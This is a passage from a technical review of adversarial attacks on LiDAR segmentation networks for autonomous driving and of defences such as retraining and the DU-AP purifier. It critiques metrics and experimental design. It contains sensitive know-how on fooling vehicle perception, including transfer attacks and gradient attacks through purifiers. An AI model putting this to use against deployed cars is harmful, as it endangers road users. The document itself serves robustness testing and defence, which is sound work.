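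But at the next larger limit, 0.016, SegPGD lowers the mIoU of both networks more than guided diffusion does at any strength, and its FRID is still only 107.8. Even single-step FGSM at 0.016 harms both networks more than guided diffusion does at strength 6, with almost the same FRID. The published mIoU results give little reason to prefer the diffusion attack.

Cars are the exception. Guided diffusion at strength 6 lowers the car IoU of RangeNet++ from 68.5 to 31.3, while SegPGD and FGSM at 0.016 lower it only to 58.0 and 53.2. The small changes made by SegPGD and FGSM mostly damage the transfer model's labels for road and sidewalk, while guided diffusion also damages its labels for cars. This advantage shrinks at higher strengths. Guided diffusion at strength 10 lowers car IoU to 16.6, and SegPGD at 0.120 lowers it to 19.6 with a slightly better FRID.

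Stronger comparisons for transfer than SegPGD also exist. *SegTrans* (2025) describes attacks on camera-image segmentation that are designed to transfer. TranSegPGD weights pixels differently to make its changes less specific to one network, and EBAD builds a single attack against several networks. Bouras and colleagues tested neither, so it remains open whether guided diffusion would still transfer better to cars.

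Bouras and colleagues set a limit of 0.004 for SegPGD but measured changes as large as 0.028, seven times the limit. They don't explain the discrepancy, and it needs checking before anyone repeats the comparison. If the program exceeded its limits, the small-change attacks were stronger than labeled.

### Measuring realism with FRID

FRID stands for Fréchet range image distance. Ran and colleagues adapted it from a standard measure for generated photographs. A program runs RangeNet++ on a set of real scans and a set of generated ones, takes the features from a middle layer, and averages them over each scan. It then compares the means $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

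$$\text{FRID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Two identical sets have an FRID of zero. In a test by Ran and colleagues on another dataset, pure noise scored 3,277 and LiDM scored 125.

Small differences in FRID mean little in these results. At strength 3, the attacked scans had a lower FRID than the clean ones, 98.6 against 106.9. The pushes are very unlikely to have made the scans more realistic, and Bouras and colleagues treat the two values as statistically indistinguishable. The rise from 106.9 to 108.6 is smaller still, so it is not evidence of a change in realism.

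Averaging over each scan also hides local damage. A deformed car with 300 points in a scan of 50,000 barely affects the average, even if no such car could exist. Bouras and colleagues also show a scene in which SegPGD at 0.120 leaves visible grainy noise while guided diffusion keeps surfaces smooth, yet SegPGD has the slightly lower FRID, so the measure can evidently rank the realism of scans differently than a human viewer would.

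FRID also depends on the network used to compute it. Bouras and colleagues used RangeNet++ because CENet had guided the attack, but RangeNet++ was also the transfer target. A scan that fools RangeNet++ has presumably changed some of that network's features, so attacks that transfer well may have a higher FRID. When they swapped the two networks, the attack lowered the mIoU of RangeNet++ by 46.4%, and FRID computed with CENet rose from 1.43 to 1.97. They call this close to the clean value, though it is 38% higher.

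Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. *SG-LDM* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists an FRID of 22.9 for LiDM on SemanticKITTI label maps, in a table adapted from the results of Ran and colleagues. That is about a fifth of the clean value in the attack paper. The same table gives LiDM an FSVD, a similar distance computed from another network's features, of 20.2. *A Self-Conditioned Representation Guided Diffusion Model for Realistic Text-to-LiDAR Scene Generation* (2025) lists an FSVD of 201 for the same generator and dataset. The number of scans and details of the set-up can apparently change such a score tenfold.

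### Low scores before the attack

CENet's mIoU is 9.2 on clean generated scans, whereas Gkillas and colleagues measured 61.7 on real scans. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that both networks do worse on generated scans, and argue that the relative fall in mIoU isolates the effect of the attack. The relative fall does separate the effect of the pushes from that of the generator's other faults, but it measures how the network behaves on scans that it already mostly fails to label. A network may be much easier to mislead on those scans than on real ones.

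Part of the problem is the generator. Xiang and colleagues found that LiDM's objects often collapse into shapeless clusters and that its scans contain noisy points near the sensor. They also trained a segmentation model on real scans plus generated ones, using the label maps as the correct labels for the generated scans. Adding LiDM's scans lowered the mIoU on real scans from 60.3 to 59.7, while adding scans from their own generator, SG-LDM, raised it to 62.1. This test may exaggerate LiDM's faults, because the label maps came from a simulated dataset, which is harder for LiDM than the SemanticKITTI maps used in the attack.

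Missing intensity could be another cause. The standard versions of CENet and RangeNet++ use intensity as well as distance, but LiDM generates only distances. Bouras and colleagues don't say what they supplied for intensity. As with the simulated cars in Scene Attack, a constant intensity value could make the networks fail for a reason unrelated to the attack.

A tester can separate these causes with real scans. Encoding and decoding a real scan with LiDM's autoencoder, without diffusion, shows how much the compression alone lowers the score. Running the networks on the original scan with constant intensity shows how much the constant intensity lowers it. The rest of the gap comes from the diffusion or from a poor match between the generated surfaces and the label map.

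### When a label no longer fits the surface

The scoring treats the label map as correct for both the clean and attacked scans, but the map isn't updated when the pushes change the surfaces.

Suppose a label map has 400 car cells, and the generator first produces a complete car there. The pushes then flatten half of the car, until 200 of those cells contain the same distances as the road around it. A network that labels these 200 cells as road is correct about the new scan, but they are scored as missed car cells because the label map hasn't changed, and the car IoU falls from 1.0 to 0.5. If the labels were updated to match the new surface, the IoU would still be 1.0.

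The published measurements make such cases plausible. The largest change to a single cell was close to 2 at every strength. If the range map uses a scale from −1 to 1, as this maximum suggests, some cells moved almost from one end of the scale to the other. The Chamfer distance, which averages how far each point is from the nearest point in the other scan, was 1.02 between attacked and clean scans at strength 6, compared with 0.10 for SegPGD with the smallest limit. Bouras and colleagues consider these larger geometric changes a strength of their method, but such changes are also the most likely to make a label wrong.

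This affects the attack's best result. If the pushes deform a car until it no longer looks like one, every network should stop labelling it as a car, including one that had no part in the attack. The large fall in car IoU on RangeNet++ could mean that the attack transfers a real weakness, or that both networks are correctly classifying the deformed shape as something other than a car. The current car scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The road scores don't either, because the road IoU of RangeNet++ fell from 66.2 to 30.7 even under the smallest SegPGD limit, which hardly changes the geometry.

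A tester can use the clean twins to separate the network's errors from changes in the scene, by scoring only cells that the network labelled correctly in the clean scan and whose distance has changed by less than, say, 5 cm. If a cell on a car door has barely moved, its label is very likely still correct, so a new error there comes from the network. A tester can also ask people to label a few dozen attacked scans without seeing the label map. If they also label the deformed cars as something else, the attack has changed the scene and not only the network's output.

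Scene Attack avoids this problem because its labels come from the ray casting. SegPGD mostly avoids it too, since its small changes leave nearly every surface where it was.

### Steering 3D points and single objects

According to Bouras and colleagues, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation via Diffusion Models in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, IEEE Transactions on Consumer Electronics, 2026) had already used guided diffusion against LiDAR segmentation, with 3D points instead of range maps. Its method also pushes each denoising step along the gradient of a segmentation loss, and geometric constraints limit what it can generate.

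Such constraints matter more when the generator places points freely than when it produces a range map, which holds only one point per ray. With free placement, it can put one point on a wall and another directly behind it, which a real scan would not contain. However, point output suits a wider range of target models, including PointNet++.

Earlier work steered the generation of single objects. Dai and Xiao (2024), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, attacked models that process the point cloud of one object. They wanted to avoid the unrealistic shapes that come from shifting points directly, and to make the attack transfer better to newer models.

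*OBJVanish* (2025) comes closer to traffic. Its method changes the verb, object and pose in a text-to-3D generator's prompt until a LiDAR detector is less confident that the generated object is there. The generator and the detector stay fixed for the 300 optimisation steps. The researchers tested pedestrians in the CARLA simulator and with five volunteers in front of a real 128-beam sensor. Because the object exists before the scan, its label stays matched to its shape. The attack targeted detectors, so the results don't carry over directly to segmentation.

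### Generators with a controllable layout

Some newer generators let the user choose where the vehicles stand, which LiDM allows only through a complete label map. *La La LiDAR* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a graph in which each node is an object and each link is a relation, such as "left of", "in front of" or "bigger than". A diffusion model turns this graph into a box for each object, with a position, size and heading. The program then fills each box with points, either from a database of real objects or from another generator. A final diffusion model generates the rest of the scan around these objects.

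Unlike the tree of the T-VAE, the graph can link any two vehicles directly. Training also penalises overlapping boxes:

$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(\text{IoU}(b_i,b_j)-\delta,\,0\big).$$

Here $b_i$ and $b_j$ are two of the $M$ boxes, and $\delta$ is a small overlap allowed without penalty. The penalty reduces collisions but doesn't rule them out. The reported collision rate was 0.06 on the nuScenes dataset and 0.14 on Waymo Open, compared with 0.07 and 0.17 for the best earlier method. The model has no explicit rule about lanes, so it can place a car across a lane if the learned relations allow it.

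No published attack appears to use La La LiDAR or another layout-controlled LiDAR generator yet. One could be fairly simple to build, since a search could adjust the boxes much as Pose Attack adjusts positions and headings, and query the victim model on each resulting scan. The labels would again be the difficult part. The 2025 version of *La La LiDAR* uses a trained segmentation network, SPVCNN, to label the generated scans. This can work for extra training data, but in an attack, SPVCNN might make the same mistake as the victim, and the mistake would then count as correct. Labels taken from the boxes would be safer, provided that the last diffusion model doesn't alter the points inside them.

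### Choosing a route

| | Scene Attack | Guided diffusion on range maps | Layout-controlled generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules | Explicit, and the tester can change them | None, but the label maps come from real traffic | Learned relations and a penalty for overlap |
| Labels | Follow from the surface that each ray hit | Can become wrong as surfaces change | Depend on the boxes or on another network |
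| Realism | Normal car shapes, but simplified sensor data | Learned from real scans, with some deformed objects | Learned from real scans |
| Access to a model | Outputs of the victim | Gradients of one network, then transfer | No attack published |

Ray-cast layouts are better for testing which traffic arrangements cause segmentation errors, because an engineer can rebuild a harmful layout with real cars but can't rebuild a distorted car generated by a diffusion model. Guided diffusion is more useful for studying how a network reacts to unusual surfaces, such as strange cargo or damaged vehicles, once someone has confirmed the labels. It also needs no queries to the target model, which helps an attacker who can't run that model but can get the weights of a similar one.

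Better generators would make the scans more realistic but wouldn't determine the correct labels. SG-LDM had an FRID of 4.4, compared with 22.9 for LiDM, but it generates only 0.63 scans per second, compared with LiDM's 1.71. *L3DR* (2026) adds a second network that corrects the 3D geometry after diffusion on the range map. Repeating the attack with either model would show how much of the reported effect depends on LiDM's faults.

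A tester could also combine the two approaches. Xiang and colleagues made simulated scans look more like real ones by adding noise for half of the diffusion steps and then removing it with SG-LDM, guided by the simulated scan's labels. Training on these converted scans together with real ones gave an mIoU of 63.7, compared with 62.5 for the unconverted scans, so the labels must still have fitted the converted scans reasonably well. The same step could give Scene Attack's worst layouts a more realistic pattern of points. The tester would then compare each car's distances before and after the conversion and discard any scan in which a car has changed shape.

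## Retraining on generated scenes and cleaning attacked scans

When a model labels certain layouts badly, its developers can add them to its training data. Ding and colleagues tried this with all four models and reported that the IoU under Scene Attack rose by 0.04 to 0.24. Another defence, purification, tries to remove harmful changes from each scan before segmentation, without changing the model. It recovers much of the performance lost to small changes in the range map, but scenes made up of ordinary cars contain no such changes to remove.

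### Training on the scenes that cause failures

For adversarial training with generated scenes, the tester first runs the attack from many random starts and keeps the resulting layouts. The simulator provides the labels. The tester then mixes these scans with the real training scans, trains the model further, and attacks it again. In symbols, the training looks for the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\Big(\underset{(S,y)}{\text{average}}\;L(S,y;w)\;+\;\lambda\,\max_{x}\,L\big(R(x,B),\,y(x);\,w\big)\Big).$$

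The first term is the usual loss on real scans $S$ with labels $y$. The second is the loss on the most harmful layout $x$ that obeys the traffic rules, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The most harmful layout depends on the model's weights, so the generated scenes go out of date as the model learns.

Adversarial training with PGD deals with this by attacking the current weights throughout training. That is harder with Scene Attack, because each search takes about 100 queries. Building 1,000 scenes against PolarSeg would take 100,000 queries, or 1.7 hours at the model's published speed, plus the time for ray casting. Training in rounds and generating a new set of scenes after each one is more practical.

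The networks distinguish 19 classes, but the vehicle IoU depends only on whether each point is labeled vehicle or non-vehicle. The tester can therefore add up the probabilities of all the vehicle classes before computing the loss, so that calling a simulated van a truck doesn't increase it. For example, if the network gives a vehicle point a 50% chance of being a car, 30% of being a truck and 10% of being another vehicle, the loss is $-\ln 0.9=0.105$.

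Ding and colleagues changed all other labels to non-vehicle for the three models with ready-made weights, but they don't say whether the retraining used two classes or all 19. They also don't report the number of generated scenes, the share of real scans in the mix or the length of the retraining.

### Scores before and after retraining

The table gives the vehicle IoU before and after retraining with scenes from each attack.

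| Model | Pose Attack, before | After | Pose-C, before | After | Scene Attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 0.390 | 0.132 | 0.650 | 0.643 | 0.525 | 0.766 |
| SqueezeSegV3 | 0.467 | 0.097 | 0.718 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.824 |
| PolarSeg | 0.884 | 0.011 | 0.911 | 0.907 | 0.851 | 0.892 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.878 | 0.081 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.912 |

Retraining on Scene Attack's scenes helped every model. PolarSeg and Cylinder3D gained much less than PointNet++ and SqueezeSegV3, but they had also lost less. Relative to the scores on transferred Point Attack scans, retraining recovered 56% of the loss for PointNet++, 67% for SqueezeSegV3, 50% for PolarSeg and 54% for Cylinder3D.

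Scores fell sharply after retraining on Pose Attack's scenes. PolarSeg's IoU dropped to 0.011, the score it would get by labelling every point as vehicle in a scan where 1.1% of the points belong to vehicles. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to Pose Attack's scenes breaking physical laws and traffic rules, which makes them differ from the original training data.

This explanation doesn't fit the scores well. Before retraining, PolarSeg had an IoU of 0.884 on Pose Attack's scenes, higher than on Scene Attack's, so Pose Attack's scenes can't have been very different from the data it was trained on. The models that labelled the scenes best before retraining also lost the largest share of their IoU after it. PolarSeg kept 1% of its earlier IoU and Cylinder3D 9%, while SqueezeSegV3 kept 21% and PointNet++ 34%.

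Training on strange data should also make the models worse on ordinary scans. If the final test used more scenes from Pose Attack, the retrained models should have improved, because they had just been trained on correctly labelled scenes of that kind. If it used other scenes, the scores before and after retraining aren't comparable.

The retraining may also have been faulty. A network trained only on generated scenes can forget what it learned from real ones, and labeling errors can teach it to classify road as vehicle. But the same fault should also have affected retraining on the other two sets of scenes, unless something about Pose Attack's scenes triggered it. The cause isn't clear from the published results, and a collapse this severe should be reproduced before anyone draws conclusions about traffic rules from it.

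### What Pose-C adds

Ding and colleagues write that training on scenes from Pose Attack and from Pose-C reduced performance, but their results barely support this for Pose-C, which is probably Pose Attack with some or all of the traffic rules. After training on Pose-C scenes, three models lost between 0.003 and 0.007, and SqueezeSegV3 gained 0.020. Without repeated training runs, none of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

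If Pose-C does follow the rules, its results weaken the explanation further. Its scenes prevented the collapse but brought almost none of the benefit of Scene Attack's scenes, so obeying the rules can't be enough to make a scene useful for training. The models already did better on Pose-C before retraining, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. PointNet++ started at an IoU of 0.650 on Pose-C and lost 0.007, while SqueezeSegV3 started at the same IoU on Scene Attack and gained 0.174.

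The difference could come from Scene Attack's denser traffic, which gives the models more training examples of half-hidden cars. The T-VAE could also contribute by placing cars more realistically. To separate these causes, a tester could retrain the same model on random lawful layouts with as many cars as Scene Attack's scenes. If those helped just as much, developers could skip the search and generate dense traffic at random.

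### Which scenes the test used

Ding and colleagues don't state which scenes they used to score the retrained models, which is the paper's most important omission. Without that detail or public code, SqueezeSegV3's rise from 0.650 to 0.824 can be interpreted in at least three ways.

If the test reused the training scenes, the model may have memorised them. If it used new scenes generated to attack the old weights, the model learned something that carries over to other layouts, though an attacker could still find new weaknesses. If Ding and colleagues reran the attack on the retrained model, the result is much stronger, because it means another 100 iterations of search failed to bring the IoU back down. They conclude that training improved robustness "against adversarial attacks", which suggests that they reran the attack but doesn't establish it.

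Even new layouts may be too easy a test, because the attack uses only two backgrounds. In the Highway scan, each cell of the range map always holds the same distance unless a car is in front. A network could memorise these distances and label everything nearer as vehicle. It would then do well on any layout in that background without learning anything about cars. SqueezeSegV3 seems especially able to do this because its filters change with position in the map. It did recover the largest share of the performance it had lost, but four models are too few to conclude much from that.

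Ding and colleagues also don't report IoU on real scans after retraining. Generated training data can raise or lower it, as Xiang and colleagues found with scans from LiDM and SG-LDM. A carmaker wouldn't accept a model that handles simulated junctions better but misses more cars on real roads, so the retraining results don't yet justify using the method.

### Cleaning the range map before segmentation

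Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, built a purifier called DU-AP for networks that work on range maps. It receives an attacked map $Y_n$ and looks for a cleaner map $Y_r$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert Y_n-Y_r\rVert^2+\lambda\,\rho(Y_r)+\mu\lVert\nabla_h Y_r\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the result close to the input map. The second, $\rho$, represents properties of range maps that a small network learns from data. The third penalises squared differences between horizontal neighbours, so it penalises real edges far more than small spikes. A 30 cm spike in one cell of a flat wall adds 0.3² twice, or 0.18, whereas the edge between a car at 10 m and a wall at 40 m adds 900. The weight $\mu$ on this term therefore has to be small, or the purifier would smear the outlines of cars.

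To solve the problem, the purifier keeps a second copy of the map, $A$, and alternates between two steps:

$$Y_r\leftarrow Y_r-\eta\big[(Y_r-Y_n)+b\,(Y_r-A)+\mu\,H\star Y_r\big],\qquad A\leftarrow G(Y_r).$$

The first step pulls $Y_r$ towards both the received map and the copy, while a learned filter $H$ smooths it along each row. In the second step, a five-layer convolutional network $G$ removes noise from the result and stores it as the new copy. (The published formula for the first step has the sign of $A$ reversed, which would push $Y_r$ away from the cleaned copy.)

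Suppose a cell's input value is 10.3 m and $G$ keeps returning 10.0 m. Without smoothing, the cell converges to $(10.3+10.0\,b)/(1+b)$, which is 10.15 m for $b=1$ and 10.03 m for $b=9$. So $b$ is the weight the purifier gives its network's output relative to the sensor reading.

DU-AP always runs the two steps for five rounds, whereas an ordinary solver would repeat them until the map stopped changing. The five rounds are trained together as one network, a technique called deep unrolling.

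### How much the purifier recovers

Gkillas and colleagues attacked LENet, a range-map network, with projected gradient descent (PGD) at three strengths. Their formula caps the change in each cell at 3, 6 or 9, which would be several metres if the map stores metres. LiDAR-SHIELD, another paper by Gkillas and colleagues, reports the same scores for LENet on SemanticKITTI but limits the total change across the map, which allows much smaller changes on average. Since the scores are identical, the experiments probably used the whole-map limit, and the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

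The attack changes the range map directly because shifts made to the 3D points lose much of their effect when a program converts the points to a grid. On SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded on a campus, attacking the 3D points lowered the mIoU from 0.527 to 0.444, and attacking the range map lowered it to 0.365. The purifier's main tests therefore assume an attacker who can edit data inside the car.

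The next table compares DU-AP with two other defences. One retrains the network on attacked maps, using a method developed for RangeNet++. The other, ATOP, comes from image recognition and combines adversarial training with a generative purifier. All scores are mIoU.

| Defence | SemanticKITTI, limit 3 | Limit 6 | Limit 9 | SemanticPOSS, limit 3 | Limit 6 | Limit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
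| None | 0.501 | 0.469 | 0.417 | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.344 |
| Retraining | 0.564 | 0.557 | 0.531 | 0.449 | 0.431 | 0.432 |
| ATOP | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.561 | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.438 |
| DU-AP | 0.609 | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.471 | 0.460 | 0.451 |
| No attack | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.527 |

DU-AP has the highest score under every attack. It recovers 69 to 74% of the lost mIoU on SemanticKITTI and 57 to 59% on SemanticPOSS. The SemanticPOSS results are slightly below the "over 60%" that Gkillas and colleagues claim for all attack strengths.

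The order changes for cars, where retraining recovered the most. At limit 6 on SemanticPOSS, the attack lowered the car IoU from 0.787 to 0.417. Retraining raised it to 0.671, DU-AP to 0.547 and ATOP to 0.528, so retraining recovered 69% of the loss and DU-AP 35%. DU-AP recovered 77% of the loss on people and 58% on poles, which also have outlines, so smeared outlines probably don't explain its weaker result on cars. This evidence favors retraining for someone who cares mainly about vehicles, but it comes from one dataset and one attack strength.

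Gkillas and colleagues also tried the defences on a test car with a 16-beam sensor during 20 minutes of city driving. They had no true labels, so they scored the results against LENet's own predictions on the unattacked scans, which makes the mIoU without an attack 1 by definition. Under the weakest attack, the DU-AP purifier raised the mIoU from 0.437 to 0.541, recovering 18% of the loss. Under the two stronger attacks it recovered 12% and 11%. Retraining did worse still, but if the labels came from the original network, the comparison is unfair to retraining, because a retrained network loses points wherever it disagrees with the original, even if it is right.

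DU-AP adds 0.05 million parameters to LENet's 4 million, compared with 5 million for ATOP. This saves memory, but parameter count is a weaker guide to running time, because a convolution uses each weight at every cell. With a 64 × 1,024 map at full resolution and five rounds, 50,000 weights require about 16 billion multiplications per scan if the rounds share them, or 3 billion if each round has its own. Gkillas and colleagues describe the purifier as fast enough for real-time use on the car's computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, but publish no running times.

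The paper also doesn't report the score on clean scans after purification, which matters because nearly every scan a car records is clean. Nor does it report results for an attack that takes the purifier into account. DU-AP is differentiable, so an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through the purifier and LENet together and search for changes that survive the cleaning. The published scores may therefore hold only against an attacker who has LENet's weights but doesn't know about the purifier.

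Diffusion-based purifiers also exist for LiDAR detectors. Gkillas and colleagues say these purifiers would need major changes to work on range maps and tend to be larger than the segmentation networks they would protect.

### Why cleaning doesn't help with ordinary cars

A purifier is designed to remove a disturbance that was added to a normal scan. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* distinguishes attacks that add a bounded disturbance from unrestricted attacks, which create a new input from scratch that is meant to stay close to ordinary data. A Scene Attack scan contains no disturbance. Every point lies where a ray met a surface, so a perfect purifier would return the scan unchanged. If SqueezeSegV3 had an IoU of 0.650 on a crowded junction before purification, it would have the same IoU afterward.

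A purifier could only raise the score by moving cars by metres or filling in parts hidden by other cars, and the scan would then show traffic that isn't there. A car half hidden behind a lorry has few points because of its position, and a filter can't recover measurements that the sensor never made.

The one exception is that a purifier trained on real scans might make simulated cars look more natural, since they lack the noise and missing points of real ones. If these differences caused part of the fall in IoU, purification could raise the score a little. That gain would come from correcting a flaw in the test and would not protect vehicles on the road.

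Neither paper ran a purifier on harmful layouts, so this argument is based on how purification works, not on measurements. A simple test would be to pass 100 Scene Attack scans and 100 random lawful ones through DU-AP and compare the IoU before and after. A similar gain on both sets would suggest that the simulator is the cause, while a gain only on the attacked scans would contradict the argument.

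### Testing a defended model

The tester should split the scenes into training and test sets before retraining. Layouts from one search often resemble one another, so all layouts from the same random start should go in the same set. At least one background should also stay out of the training data. The invented scores below show why.

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes used for retraining | 0.65 | 0.85 |
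| New layouts, same backgrounds | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| New layouts, new background | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| New attack on the current weights | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Real validation scans | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The IoU rose by 0.20 on the training scenes (first row) but by only 0.04 in a new background, so most of the improvement depended on surroundings that the model had memorised. The model also became worse on real scans. A developer should reject this version, even though its gain on the training scenes is larger than the published gains of three of the four models.

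The new attack should use as many queries and random starts as the old one. The tester should also repeat the small-change attacks, since retraining on crowded traffic scenes may not help against them. This is fairly easy in LiDAR-SHIELD because the retrained weights load through the same function as the old ones and the attack code stays the same. To test a model that uses a purifier, the tester should put the purifier in the same service as the segmentation network. If the purifier's code lets gradients pass, the /gradient endpoint can then return gradients through both, so PGD attacks the whole system.

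On real scans, the tester should report the mIoU over all 19 classes as well as the vehicle IoU. After retraining with only two labels, the network could still segment cars as well as before but no longer distinguish road from pavement.

Finally, the tester should train the model several times with different random seeds, and do the same for a control model that gets equally long extra training on real scans alone. If the IoU varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.014, so PolarSeg's change of 0.004 after training on Pose-C scenes could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.006, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 0.04 but still too large to interpret a change of 0.004.
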